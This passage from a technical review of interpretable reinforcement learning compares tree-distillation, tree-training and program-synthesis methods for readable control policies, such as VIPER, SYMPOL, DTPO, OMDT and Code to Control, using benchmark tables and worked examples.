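Ringer and Tokic used the distillation method from Kohler and colleagues' 2024 paper on ten tasks and allowed each tree up to 1,024 leaves. Besides cart-pole and the pendulum, the results were:

| Task | Teacher's return | Tree's return |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −84 | −86 |
| Mountain car | −101 | −102 |
| Mountain car, continuous | 94 | 94 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
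| Lunar lander | 149 | 233 |
| Lunar lander, continuous | 262 | 236 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 |

In the continuous versions, the policy sets the strength of an engine instead of switching it on or off. The trees come close to their teachers on most tasks and beat the teacher on one version of lunar lander, perhaps because the teacher had overfitted. They score much lower than their teachers on the running robot and on Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot. The Walker2d tree is also less reliable, with returns that vary by about 1,061 either side of the average, compared with 401 for the teacher.

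Ringer and Tokic think the limit on leaves is probably the cause. Both robots have six joints, so each leaf has to fix six forces, and 1,024 combinations may be too few for a smooth gait. The VIPER tree for HalfCheetah, which had nearly five times as many leaves, stayed much closer to its teacher. But its teacher was far weaker, and the smaller tree still had the higher return, though the set-ups may differ in other ways. Kohler and colleagues' 2024 paper reports that small trees matched the teacher on HalfCheetah and failed on Walker2d, so the two papers agree on Walker2d but disagree on HalfCheetah.

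A tree with a fixed action in each leaf can switch abruptly between actions, even on easy tasks. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a tree copied a network that balanced a pole with small, smooth forces. The tree could apply only a few levels of force and switched rapidly between them. This switching could wear out a real motor without lowering the return in a simulation.

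### Pruning a policy tree

Since a tree with 1,024 leaves is too large to read, Ringer and Tokic then prune it. The usual methods cut every branch below a certain depth, or merge cases once nearly all of them lead to the same action. Ringer and Tokic's own method instead removes the parts of the tree that the policy seldom uses:

1. Run the policy and count how often it visits each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least-visited nodes and run the smaller tree.
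3. If the return is still high enough, keep the change. If not, split the batch in half and try each half separately.
4. Wherever two neighbouring leaves state the same action, merge them.
5. Repeat until no node can go, including those that earlier rounds had to keep.

A new tree has to earn at least

min( max(R − Δ, Φ), Γ )

where R is the return of the last accepted tree, Δ is the largest drop allowed in one step, and Φ is a floor that stops many small drops from adding up. Γ is the original tree's return minus Δ. It keeps the requirement from rising when a pruned tree happens to do better than the original. Suppose the original tree earns 236.5 and the user allows a drop of 5% per step and 30% overall. Then Δ is 11.8, Φ is 165.6 and Γ is 224.7. If the last accepted tree earned 226.9, the next one needs 215.1.

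On the continuous lunar lander, the return did not fall steadily as the tree shrank:

| Leaves | Return |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 |
| 126 | 163.5 |
| 121 | 136.8 |
| 32 | 206.4 |
| 29 | 185.3 |

The 32-leaf tree has about 3% of the original leaves and still solves the task on average. It also does better than trees four times its size, possibly because some of the branches removed in between were harmful. The difference could also be noise, since the returns of these trees varied by 91 to 158 either side of the average. Across the ten tasks, this method usually kept more of the return than pruning by depth or by uniformity.

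In safety-critical work, pruning by use can remove a branch needed in an emergency. If no engine fails during the test runs, a branch for engine failure gets no visits, and removing it leaves the measured return unchanged. Ringer and Tokic recognise that some rarely visited nodes are essential, so they run the tree again after every cut, but this protects only the branches that the test episodes use. Designers would have to deliberately include emergencies in those episodes or exempt certain branches from pruning.

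### Unreadable trees, poor teachers and wasted leaves

Many distilled trees are still far too large to read. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) describes a separate tree for each agent in a team, with about 1,800 tests per tree at depth 15 and 4,200 at depth 20. To aid auditing, it reports how often each measurement appears in the tests. The distance to the nearest target appears most often, in 18% of them, but this frequency is little help in predicting what an agent will do in a given state.

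A strict limit on depth keeps the tree readable but makes copying harder. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends VIPER to teams and limits the trees to a depth of six, or 64 leaves. In one task, two defenders have to split up to cover two targets. If each tree learns from its teacher separately, the trees may not coordinate well, especially if they are shallow, so *MAVIPER* grows them together and uses each agent's predicted actions to train the others.

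Distillation also depends on the teacher. Kohler and colleagues' 2024 paper reports that trees performed poorly when the teacher's training had not converged. Small flaws matter less because a simple tree can smooth them out, as probably happened on lunar lander. A teacher that has learned the wrong goal is a more serious problem, because a faithful tree will copy its behavior. According to the instructions for the Atari game Seaquest, players should rescue divers, but they get no points for picking one up. The network learned to shoot enemies instead of bringing divers to the surface, and the tree copied it. Because the tree was readable code, the researchers could add one line that sends the submarine up once it has a diver, which raised the share of games with at least one rescue from 18.6% to 98.5%.

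A small decision tree can perform poorly even when it copies a perfect teacher, because it may be too small to represent the teacher's policy. On a grid of slippery ice with holes, for example, the teacher may follow a route that needs a different action on almost every square. A tree with eight leaves cannot follow that route, but VIPER still uses leaves on squares along it that the tree will never reach, leaving too few for the squares it does reach. Vos and Verwer (2023) found this on a 12-by-12 grid in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*. VIPER's tree scored 0.19 on the normalized scale, while a tree of the same depth optimised directly for return scored 0.68.

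DAgger's bound allows such a failure, because its ε stays large when no permitted tree can match the teacher's actions. More data or more rounds will not reduce it. *SPOT* (2025) calls this problem an "imitation gap", meaning that the best readable policy may behave quite differently from the best policy overall. On the ice, for example, the best readable policy might take a longer route that needs only a few different actions, and rewarding agreement with the teacher does not direct the search toward that route.

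## Training a decision tree policy directly

If the best readable policy behaves differently from any good neural network, a program can find it only by optimizing the tree's own return. Deep reinforcement learning improves a network by gradient descent, which does not work on an ordinary decision tree. Researchers have tried to get around this by replacing the tree's hard splits with soft ones, using the gradient of a similar function, or refitting the whole tree after every step. Others search through all small trees without gradients, or make building the tree part of the task.

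### Why gradient descent fails on yes/no tests

Gradient descent calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the objective, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that improves it. This calculation is useful in a neural network because almost any small change in a weight slightly changes the output.

The first test in the small cart-pole tree is whether the pole's angle is greater than −0.02. For a pole at 0.047, moving this threshold to −0.019 or −0.03 does not change the action. The derivative of the action with respect to the threshold is zero in every state except one that lies exactly on the threshold, where the action jumps and the derivative does not exist. Moving the threshold to 0.2 would ruin the policy, but the derivative does not reflect this. The choice of feature is also a problem because there is nothing halfway between testing the angle and testing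 the velocity.

### Soft trees and their conversion

A soft tree replaces each yes/no test with a weight between 0 and 1. Silva and colleagues use a formula that Suárez and Lutsko introduced for prediction tasks in 1999:

μ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(β·x − φ)))

Here x is the list of measurements, β holds their weights, φ is the threshold, and α sets how steeply μ rises from 0 to 1 around that threshold. The node's output is μ times the output of its "yes" branch plus 1 − μ times the output of its "no" branch. Every leaf therefore contributes to every decision, and a small change in any number slightly changes the result.

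An invented cart-pole tree with one node has weights of 1 for the pole's angle, 0.5 for its angular velocity and 0 for the other inputs, with φ = 0 and α = 10. Its "yes" leaf pushes right with probability 0.9 and its "no" leaf with probability 0.1. For a pole at 0.047 that is tipping at 0.025, the weighted sum is 0.0595 and μ is 0.645. The probability of pushing right is 0.645 × 0.9 + 0.355 × 0.1, or about 62%. For a pole at 0.042 that is swinging back at −0.53, μ is only 0.10 and the probability of pushing right is 18%, so the policy usually pushes left, which slows the swing.

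An operator could not easily follow a large tree of this kind, so Silva and colleagues discretize it after training. Each node keeps only the measurement with the largest weight, and the program divides the threshold by that weight so that it applies to the raw measurement. Each leaf keeps only its most probable action. The invented tree becomes "if the angle is greater than 0, push right; otherwise, push left".

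For the second pole, the converted tree pushes right where the soft tree would usually have pushed left. Conversion discarded the angular velocity, which had dominated the sum because it was over twelve times as large as the angle, though it had half the weight. In a deeper tree, such changes can occur at every node, and nothing in the training discourages them because the program measured only the soft tree's return.

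Silva and colleagues also compared Q-learning and policy gradient as ways to train soft trees. They analysed a chain of four positions with rewards in the middle two, where the best threshold is 2.5. With the leaves already set correctly, the Q-learning updates cancel out at five thresholds, four of them wrong, so training could get stuck at a wrong one. The policy gradient updates cancel out at only one threshold, which is 2.465 or 2.535 depending on the starting position. They chose the policy gradient method PPO for this reason, though a four-state example cannot establish which approach works better on larger tasks.

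### Scores before and after conversion

Silva and colleagues tested trees with 2 to 32 leaves, rule lists with 1 to 32 rules, and networks with up to 32 hidden layers, and reported the best of each. The copied tree in the last row is an ordinary tree fitted to the actions of the best model on each task:

| Policy | Cart-pole | Lunar lander | Wildfire tracking | StarCraft II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
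| Soft tree | 500 | 97.9 | −32.0 | 6.6 |
| Soft rule list | 500 | 84.5 | −32.3 | 11.3 |
| Neural network | 500 | 87.7 | −86.7 | 6.6 |
| Converted tree | 499.5 | −88.0 | −36.4 | 4.2 |
| Converted rule list | 414.4 | −78.4 | −39.8 | 0.7 |
| Copied tree | 66.3 | −280.9 | −67.9 | −3.0 |

Only the soft tree matches or outperforms the network on every task, but nobody can follow it as a series of yes/no steps. The converted tree matches the network on cart-pole, performs worse on lunar lander and StarCraft II, and performs better on wildfire tracking.

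On lunar lander, converting the soft tree lowered its score by 186 points. Before conversion, it led the network by only 10 points, less than the network's variation of 21, and neither came near the 200 points that count as success. A well-trained network can score much higher, so matching this one is weak evidence that the soft tree can match deep reinforcement learning.

Wildfire tracking is the best result for readable policies. Two drones have to stay close to two fires that spread from the southeast of a map to the northwest, and the reward is the negative of their distance from the fires. The converted tree ignores the actions for flying south and east, and only checks how far a drone has to go north or west. A firefighter could check this sensible rule against how the fires spread. But the network did so badly that even the copied tree beat it. Silva and colleagues found that networks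 succeeded only with a narrow range of architectures, so a better network might have closed the gap.

In the StarCraft II task, three units explore a map and fight enemies. The policy receives 37 measurements and chooses among 10 actions. The soft rule list scored highest by a wide margin, but it lost almost all of that score when it was converted into a readable one. A soft model's high score is therefore a poor guide to how well the readable model made from it will perform.

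Silva and colleagues also report that their readable trees earned up to seven times the reward of a copied tree. That figure comes from cart-pole, where the copied tree scored only 66. A later copied tree of depth five scored 446 on the same task, so the sevenfold gap mainly reflects how poor the first copy was.

Vos and Verwer implemented the method for their 2023 paper on optimal trees, but left the converted trees out of the analysis because they did no better than a random policy. Some later methods convert the tree only partly. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026), for example, trains a soft tree with PPO, then makes each test a hard yes or no but keeps the weighted sum. It also removes small weights and redundant branches, and repeats the process until the balance between size and performance is acceptable. Such a tree should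 lose less performance in conversion, but an operator may have to do arithmetic at every node.

### SYMPOL and borrowed gradients

Conversion loses nothing if the tree is already hard during training. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) introduced SYMPOL, which trains a hard tree directly using a straight-through operator.

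Each node has a score for every measurement and uses only the measurement with the highest score. It calculates a value between 0 and 1, as in a soft tree, but rounds it before choosing a branch. The program ignores this rounding when it calculates the gradient. For example, a value of 0.64 is rounded to 1, so the state goes entirely down one branch. The rounded function has a slope of zero at that point, but the program uses the slope of the soft function, 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.23. This gradient belongs to a slightly different function, so following it may not improve the tree. Every return measured in training is still the return of an ordinary decision tree.

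Training a tree is less stable than training a neural network, because a change to the top test can send every state down a different path. SYMPOL therefore collects more experience before each update as training goes on, ending with 128 times as many steps as at the start. It also uses a neural network to estimate the value of states, which helps judge the tree's actions. The finished policy doesn't use this network, so nobody has to read it.

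Marton and colleagues compared SYMPOL with the alternatives over five training runs of a million steps each. The copied trees come from the neural network by a method similar to DAgger:

| Policy | Cart-pole | Acrobot | Lunar lander | Mountain car, continuous | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYMPOL tree | 500 | −80 | −57 | 94 | −323 |
| Converted soft tree | 128 | −205 | −221 | −10 | −1,343 |
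| Copied tree, depth 5 | 446 | −97 | −197 | 97 | −1,251 |
| Copied tree, depth 8 | 476 | −75 | −150 | 96 | −854 |
| Neural network | 500 | −72 | 241 | 95 | −191 |
| Soft tree | 500 | −77 | −124 | −4 | −310 |

On cart-pole and the pendulum, the soft tree did well but its converted version failed, so the loss came from conversion. The converted cart-pole tree scored 128, while Silva and colleagues reported 499.5. Marton and colleagues chose training settings to suit the soft tree rather than the converted one, which may explain part of the difference. On lunar lander, the soft tree did poorly even before conversion.

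SYMPOL's trees averaged about 50 nodes after pruning, compared with 292 for the copied trees of depth eight. SYMPOL's trees performed as well as the network on cart-pole and nearly as well on two other tasks. Marton and colleagues also found that VIPER, the weighted copying method, did about as well as their simpler copies when the trees were small. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) repeats this finding and SYMPOL's scores.

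SYMPOL still clearly fails on lunar lander, scoring 298 points below the network. Small tree size may not be the cause, since Ringer and Tokic's pruned 32-leaf tree averaged 206 on the continuous version of the task. The two results are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that better small trees exist and that SYMPOL did not find them.

Marton and colleagues think that trees suit tasks with distinct categories better than tasks governed by physics, where the right action often depends on several measurements at once. In small grid worlds, where each test in the tree checks whether a certain object is on a certain square, SYMPOL usually came close to the network. On one grid with a gap in a wall of lava, it scored 0.953, compared with 0.760 for the network.

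Reading one of these trees also exposed a flaw in its training. In the DistShift task, a program has to reach a goal while avoiding lava, and both are always in the same places. The tree solved the task, but the conditions it checked showed that it had only learned to follow the wall and avoid lava, not to look for the goal. As with the asthma rule, a reader could see the flaw without first having to think of an experiment. When Marton and colleagues moved the goal and the lava, the tree got stuck, as did the neural networks. They retrained it with random positions, and the new tree learned to recognise the goal.

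### DTPO and refitting the tree at every step

Vos and Verwer avoid differentiating the tree altogether. Their 2024 method, Decision Tree Policy Optimization (DTPO), uses the gradient to work out which action probabilities would be better in each state, then fits a new tree to those probabilities:

```
start with one leaf that gives every action the same probability
repeat 1,500 times:
    run the tree for 10,000 steps
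    estimate how much better or worse than expected each action was
    in each state, move the probabilities along the policy gradient
    fit a regression tree to the moved probabilities
    keep the new tree if it improves the objective
    every tenth time, make each leaf choose its likeliest action
        and test the result
return the best tree tested
```

A regression tree predicts numbers instead of categories. CART builds it by choosing the questions that most reduce the squared error.

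Suppose the first cart-pole tree pushes left or right with probability 0.5 each. The update changes the logarithms of these probabilities. If a push to the right turns out one unit better than expected, a learning rate of 1 adds 0.5 to the logarithm for "right" and subtracts 0.5 from that for "left". After rescaling to sum to 1, the probabilities are 0.73 for right and 0.27 for left. A push to the left that turns out one unit worse than expected gives the same result.

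If it is always better to push in the direction the pole leans, the target probability of pushing right is 0.73 in states where the pole leans right and 0.27 in states where it leans left. Asking whether the angle is greater than zero separates these states best, so CART puts that question at the top of the new tree. Later rounds move the probabilities closer to 0 and 1 and add more questions.

DTPO builds a new tree in each round, so it can replace a bad first question, unlike methods that only add branches. But the new tree has no information about situations missing from the latest batch, so the batches have to be large. Vos and Verwer suggest batches of 50,000 steps for harder tasks.

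They compared DTPO with VIPER on 17 tasks, allowing each tree 16 leaves, and trained a DQN and a PPO network on the same tasks. VIPER copied the DQN. Each figure is an average over three training runs:

| Task | VIPER tree | DTPO tree | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 367 | 494 | 306 | 493 |
| Cart-pole, starting with the pole down | 444 | 414 | 599 | 517 |
| Pendulum, two actions | −207 | −628 | −154 | −149 |
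| Slippery ice, 12 by 12 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Navigation in three dimensions | 0.0 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 53.2 |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Noughts and crosses | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Traffic lights | 28.2 | 26.3 | 29.8 | −37.2 |

VIPER scored higher on ten of the 17 tasks and DTPO on the other seven. VIPER's performance tends to follow its teacher's, and it failed on the navigation task, where its DQN teacher learned nothing useful. DTPO has no teacher, but it shares some of PPO's weaknesses. In the ice task, for example, a policy rarely reaches the goal by chance, and both methods did badly. A designer with a simulator could run both tree methods and keep the better tree.

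The better of the two trees narrowly beat both networks on four tasks, tied with the better network on two and lost on 11. Many of the losses were also small, but the gaps were larger on the swing-up task and the pendulum. More leaves helped on the swing-up task, but trees needed 64 to 128 to come close to the best return, far more than an operator could keep in mind.

### Optimal trees for small, known problems

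None of these methods can show that its tree is the best of its size. In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Vos and Verwer present OMDT, which can do so for problems with a limited number of states and known probabilities of moving between them. OMDT turns the search for a tree into a mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers.

The main variables are state-action frequencies. The frequency x(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later times discounted by a factor γ per step. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a policy starts in state A, moves to B and stays there. Its frequency is 1 in A and 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9 in B. If each step in B earns 2 and the step in A earns nothing, the return is 9 × 2 = 18.

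The program maximises the return

Σ x(s, a) × r(s, a)

where r is the expected reward, under the condition that, for every state s,

Σ x(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s′, a, s) × x(s′, a)

The left side adds up the actions taken in s. On the right, p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s′, a, s) is the probability that action a leads from s′ to s. The policy can therefore leave a state only as often as it enters that state. In the example, the condition for B is 9 = 0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.9 × 9.

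Without further conditions, the solution would be the best policy of any size. Vos and Verwer restrict it to small trees:

- Each decision node uses exactly one feature and one threshold.
- Each state follows the branches that these tests determine.
- Each leaf states exactly one action.
- The frequency x(s, a) is zero unless the leaf that s reaches states action a.

As with the optimal checklists, a solver has proved that a tree is the best permitted one when the optimality gap reaches zero.

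Vos and Verwer applied this to 13 small problems, with trees of at most seven decision nodes and eight leaves. Keeping the trees small enough to read often reduced performance very little. In eight of the problems, including a simplified blackjack, stock management and traffic lights, the tree scored 0.92 or more on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best policy of any size. In the navigation problem, a tree that copied the optimal policy exactly needed 68 decision nodes, but one with seven performed equally well.

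The other five trees scored between 0.43 and 0.70. The solver had not finished any of these problems after two hours, so better trees may exist. On the tiger problem, the tree scored 0.52, but a later run of the same method found a tree of the same depth that scored 0.81. These low scores are therefore weak evidence that small trees cannot do well.

Vos and Verwer gave VIPER a perfect teacher, but OMDT still matched or beat it on 11 of the 13 problems. One reason is that VIPER wastes leaves on states that the small tree never reaches, as on the 12-by-12 ice. Another is that it fits its trees with CART, which is greedy. In the XOR problem, neither of two features is informative alone, as with the two medicines, and VIPER scored 0.34 while OMDT scored 1.00. A better fitting method might have removed this weakness without abandoning imitation.

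The most important exception is noughts and crosses, the largest problem, with 2,424 states. VIPER scored 0.80 in 21 seconds, while OMDT scored 0.43 after two hours. OMDT's program for this game has more than 61,000 variables and 218,000 conditions, and in the worst case the solving time grows exponentially with size. OMDT also needs the complete table of probabilities, which designers have for a board game but rarely for a patient or an aircraft.

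### SPOT and a faster search

OMDT is slow partly because every state depends on every other. An action in one state changes how often the policy visits the rest, so the solver has to consider them all at once. *SPOT* removes this link by working in rounds. Each round first calculates the value V of every state under the current tree, then holds these values fixed and looks for the tree that maximises

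Σ w(s) × Q(s, the tree's action in s)

where Q is the return from taking that action once and following the old tree afterwards, and w(s) is the weight given to state s. With the values fixed, the only thing the states still share is the tree.

The search then has to branch only on the tree's own features, thresholds and leaf actions, not on separate variables for every state. To rule out a whole group of trees, the program takes the best result that any tree in the group can achieve for each state and adds these results up. No single tree in the group can beat this total, so if it is lower than the score of a tree already found, the program discards the group. The program can calculate each state's result separately, so the work divides easily among several processors.

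On a 4,093-state model of the FireWire network protocol, a standard solver took 11,528 seconds to complete one round. The new search took 16 seconds on ten processor cores, about 720 times as fast. Both times are for a single round, and a good policy may need many.

The faster method also has a weaker guarantee. *SPOT* proves that the rounds lead to an optimal policy if a tree within the size limit can represent the best policy possible without that limit. When the limit rules that policy out, the best tree for one round may be worse over a whole episode. The weights w(s) should reflect how often the policy visits each state, but the experiments set them all to 1 for simplicity. A tree can then waste leaves on states it never reaches, as VIPER's trees do.

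The returns after an hour were mixed. With trees of depth three, *SPOT* beat OMDT on five of nine problems, mostly by small amounts, and lost on four. On FireWire it scored −0.01, slightly worse than random, while OMDT scored 0.05. *SPOT* reached 0.64 when it started from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes. *SPOT* reports this as a gain of 1,202%, which is so large mainly because OMDT's score was close to zero. With trees of depth four, it beat OMDT on seven of the nine problems and reached 0.64 on FireWire without starting from OMDT's tree.

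### Building the tree through extra actions

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) changes the task and leaves the learning method almost unchanged. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the formal name for a task with states, actions and rewards. The paper adds information-gathering actions, each of which compares one feature with a threshold. The policy receives only an upper and a lower bound for each feature, and has to narrow these bounds before it takes one of the task's original actions.

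In cart-pole, the four measurements are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, so the policy starts with those bounds for each one. It might first compare the pole's angle with 0.5. If the angle is higher, its bounds become 0.5 and 1, and the policy can make another comparison or push the cart. After a push, all the bounds return to 0 and 1 for the next decision. The policy receives a small penalty for each comparison, which discourages unnecessary ones.

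Any fixed policy that chooses its actions from these bounds alone is equivalent to a decision tree. To extract the tree, a program gives the policy the starting bounds and records its first comparison, then follows both outcomes in the same way until every path ends in an ordinary action. A neural network can learn the policy, and the extracted tree reproduces the network's behaviour exactly.

Topin and colleagues tested the idea with three learning methods on three small tasks. On a 200-step cart-pole with trees of depth two, average returns were 198.7 to 200, compared with 200 for VIPER. In a task about making items in the right order, the trees were about four levels deep instead of six, with almost the same return. In the third task, a vehicle chooses between a slow, safe lane and two faster lanes with potholes. When the tree was too shallow to avoid the potholes, the new method's tree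 kept the vehicle in the safe lane, whereas VIPER still imitated a teacher that dodged them. Topin and colleagues designed this road to show the difference, so the result does not show how often the problem arises elsewhere.

The method has proved hard to extend. In *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs*, Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2023) tried it on simple classification tasks with 16 data points and two features, where a tree with three questions can classify every point correctly. They ran two deep learning methods five times on each of seven such tasks, and neither consistently found the best tree.

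The difficulty comes from hiding the features. At the top of the tree, the policy gets the same input in every state, and whether a comparison is useful depends on what the policy will do after each answer, which it has not yet learned. The policy also cannot use memory or choose at random, since an ordinary tree does neither. Learning good policies under such restrictions is an open problem in other settings too. When Kohler and colleagues replaced parts of the method with exact calculations, they found that the main cause of failure was approximating the policy or its Q-function with neural networks.

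They also found a remedy for classification, where a program can treat building the tree as a task with no hidden information and calculate the exact best balance between accuracy and size. This requires each case to be a separate decision, so it does not work for tasks such as cart-pole, where each action affects the next state.

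## Programs and formulas as policies

Each test in an ordinary decision tree can only compare one measurement with one threshold. A policy written as code can also do arithmetic, remember earlier observations and handle a varying number of objects.

### What code can express that a tree cannot

A sensible policy for the video game Pong moves the paddle to where the ball will be a few moments later. A program can compute that position in one line by adding five times the ball's velocity to its current height. An ordinary decision tree has to approximate the sum in steps. If it divides the ball's height and velocity into ten ranges each, it needs separate paddle thresholds for each of the 100 combinations. A formula can also set a force that varies smoothly, which a tree with fixed actions cannot.

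Memory matters when the current observation omits relevant information. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) includes a StarCraft II program in which each long-range unit records when it last fired. The unit retreats if an enemy close-combat unit comes within 2.8 map units, or within 5.7 during the few steps after a shot. Allied close-combat units compare all the enemy long-range units in view, however many there are, and attack the one with the lowest combined score for distance, health and shields.

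A tree could do much of this if a designer added the ball's predicted height, or the time since the last shot, to its inputs. A search over programs can find such quantities without the designer thinking of them first.

### Early programs and linear policies

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, searched for policies in a small language with arithmetic, if-then choices and access to earlier sensor readings. To make the search manageable, they specified an outline in which tests choose between PID controllers, standard engineering formulas that respond to the current error, its recent total and its rate of change. The search filled in the tests and the numbers.

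One resulting program controls the accelerator of a simulated racing car. It uses only two of the 29 sensors, for engine speed and position on the track. The target engine speed is 0.44 if the car is almost exactly on the centre line and 0.40 otherwise. With e for the target minus the current speed, the output is

3.97e + 0.01 × (sum of the last five values of e) + 48.79 × (previous speed − current speed)

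If the engine speed has been steady at 0.42, the output is 0.08 when the car is on the centre line and −0.08 when it is not, so the car speeds up gently on the line and eases off elsewhere.

The search looked for the program whose actions were closest to those of a trained network. It also added situations that the program itself got into, much as DAgger does. On the easier of two tracks, the program took 61.6 seconds a lap and the network took 54.3. On the harder one, the program took 159 seconds and the network took 110. On four new tracks, the program finished every race and the network crashed in every one.

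Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and Zilles (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, re-examined four papers with results of this kind. Networks could generalise as well as programs when they had the same few inputs and a reward that allowed safer behaviour, such as driving slowly. The racing program may therefore have coped with new tracks because it drove slowly and ignored most of the sensors, rather than because it was a program.

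Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, used linear policies, which calculate each action as a weighted sum of the current measurements. Their method, augmented random search, starts with every weight at zero. In each round it tries several random changes to the weights, running one episode with each change and one with its opposite. It then moves the weights by

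step size × average of [(return with the change − return with the opposite) × change]

The method therefore moves the weights towards helpful changes and away from harmful ones. It also rescales the measurements, adjusts the step size to the spread of the returns and can ignore the least successful changes.

On Humanoid, a simulated two-legged figure, the linear policies reached a return of more than 11,500, the highest reported at the time. This shows that the task did not need a deep network, but it is weaker evidence that the policies walked well. Recht argued in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that such benchmarks seem to be more about exploiting the simulator's approximations than about learning reasonable ways to walk. A linear policy for Humanoid is also too large to read. With 376 measurements and 17 motors, it has 6,392 weights, more than the cart-pole network with two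 layers of 64 neurons.

### How Code to Control writes a policy

Verma and colleagues had to design a language and an outline before they could search. A language model can write ordinary Python and already has general knowledge of games and machines. Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, applied this to six Atari games, the game Flappy Bird and ten simulated control tasks, most of them walking robots. For the games, the procedure is:

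```
give the language model the list of objects, the possible actions
    and general advice on writing controllers
the model writes a Python function that turns the objects into an action
repeat for 20 episodes:
    the function plays one episode
    save the function if its score is the best so far
    give the model its latest function, the record of play and the score
    the model writes a revised function
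return the best function saved
```

The list gives each object's position, size and velocity. The model receives no description of how the game works and no demonstration. It takes no part in play, which makes the policy fast. The finished function chooses an action in 11.4 microseconds, whereas a language model that chose every action took 1.29 seconds. Code can play at least as well as a model that deliberates over each move. On 16 one-player text games, *AutoHarness* (2026) reports an average reward of 0.870 for policies written as code and 0.844 for GPT-5.2 with a high level of reasoning.

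Saving the best version is essential because revisions often make a program worse. In Ahmed and colleagues' Atari tests, 72% of the 360 episodes scored below the best earlier episode of the same run. The best controller typically appeared around the fifth of the 20 episodes.

### The revision that won at Pong

An early Pong program aimed the paddle at the ball's current height and kept still whenever the paddle was within 8 pixels of it. It scored −8, which means that it lost by eight points. The record of play showed the paddle repeatedly arriving late, and the language model rewrote the rule:

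```
target = ball's height + 5 × ball's vertical velocity

paddle more than 4 pixels above the target?   yes -> down
paddle more than 4 pixels below the target?   yes -> up

no  -> stay
```

Heights are measured in pixels from the top of the screen. Suppose the ball is at 100 and moving down by 3 pixels per time step, and the paddle is at 104. The old program keeps the paddle still because the ball is only 4 pixels away. The new one calculates a target of 100 + 5 × 3 = 115, which is 11 pixels below the paddle, and moves the paddle down. In the next episode the score rose to +18, out of a possible 21.

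Prediction may not account for all of the improvement, since the margin shrank from 8 pixels to 4 at the same time and each score comes from a single episode. The idea came partly from the prompt, which recommended using velocities and acting on where objects are going instead of where they are.

The code also shows that the new program does not account for bounces, so the target can lie outside the playing field when the ball approaches the top or bottom wall.

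### Results against PPO

PPO networks trained for 100,000 steps scored lower than the written controllers on all six Atari games. After 20 million steps, PPO scored higher on Pong, Breakout and Freeway but still lower on Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby. The Pong controller needed only 25,312 steps of play and seven calls to the language model.

These scores are weaker evidence than they appear. The controllers are given a list of named objects that other software has to extract from the image. Ahmed and colleagues also report the median of only three runs, each scored by its best single episode. The best of 20 episodes reflects luck as well as skill. If 20 equally good controllers played one episode each and their scores followed a normal distribution, the highest score would on average be about 1.9 standard deviations above their true mean. Scoring the chosen controller on 100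 new episodes would remove this bias.

The Flappy Bird test shows a practical advantage of code. Controllers written for the standard game still survived to the time limit with stronger gravity, added drag or a narrower gap. Where they failed, a search that adjusted their numbers without changing the logic restored full survival in three of five cases. The search did not help when gravity was reversed, because that requires different logic.

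### Written features and fitted weights

A robot's policy has to set the force of every motor, and language models are poor at guessing precise numbers. Ahmed and colleagues therefore divide the work. The language model looks at 40 examples of random movement and writes 14 features. For the running robot HalfCheetah, these include the body's height, its forward velocity, the sum of the back leg's joint angles and a sine wave that serves as a clock. Augmented random search then fits a table of weights W in

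forces = W × features

and the program limits the results to the forces the motors can produce. The model writes six sets of features and the program keeps the best, but the model does not revise a set after seeing its return.

The comparison here is with a planner that could consult the true simulator before every action, not with PPO:

| Task | Written features | Planner | Distance covered by written features |
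|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,959 | 893 | 212.6 m |
| Swimmer | 321 | 318 | 12.8 m |
| Walker2d | 1,389 | 335 | 3.1 m |
| Hopper | 1,155 | 229 | 1.5 m |
| Humanoid | 473 | 1,861 | −0.4 m |

HalfCheetah and Swimmer earn reward only by moving forward, and their controllers do move forward. The other three robots also earn reward at every step for staying up, so a controller can get a fair return while hardly moving.

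The planner was a weak baseline. The networks that Ringer and Tokic trained scored more than twice as high as these controllers on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and their trees also scored higher, though the set-ups may differ. On Humanoid, the linear policies of Mania and colleagues scored over 20 times as high using the same kind of search. Different search budgets and versions of the task may explain part of this gap, but 14 features may also be too few to describe a body with 17 motors.

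### Other systems from 2025 and 2026

Zhang, Cui and colleagues gave a coding agent the simulator's source code so that it could read the physics and rewards directly. The agent's programs beat standard deep reinforcement learning on 15 of 16 tasks, in tests of 100 episodes each. On the continuous lunar lander, their average score was 290, compared with 228 for PPO. DreamerV3, a stronger learning method that learns its own model of the task, did better than the programs on two versions of a walking robot.

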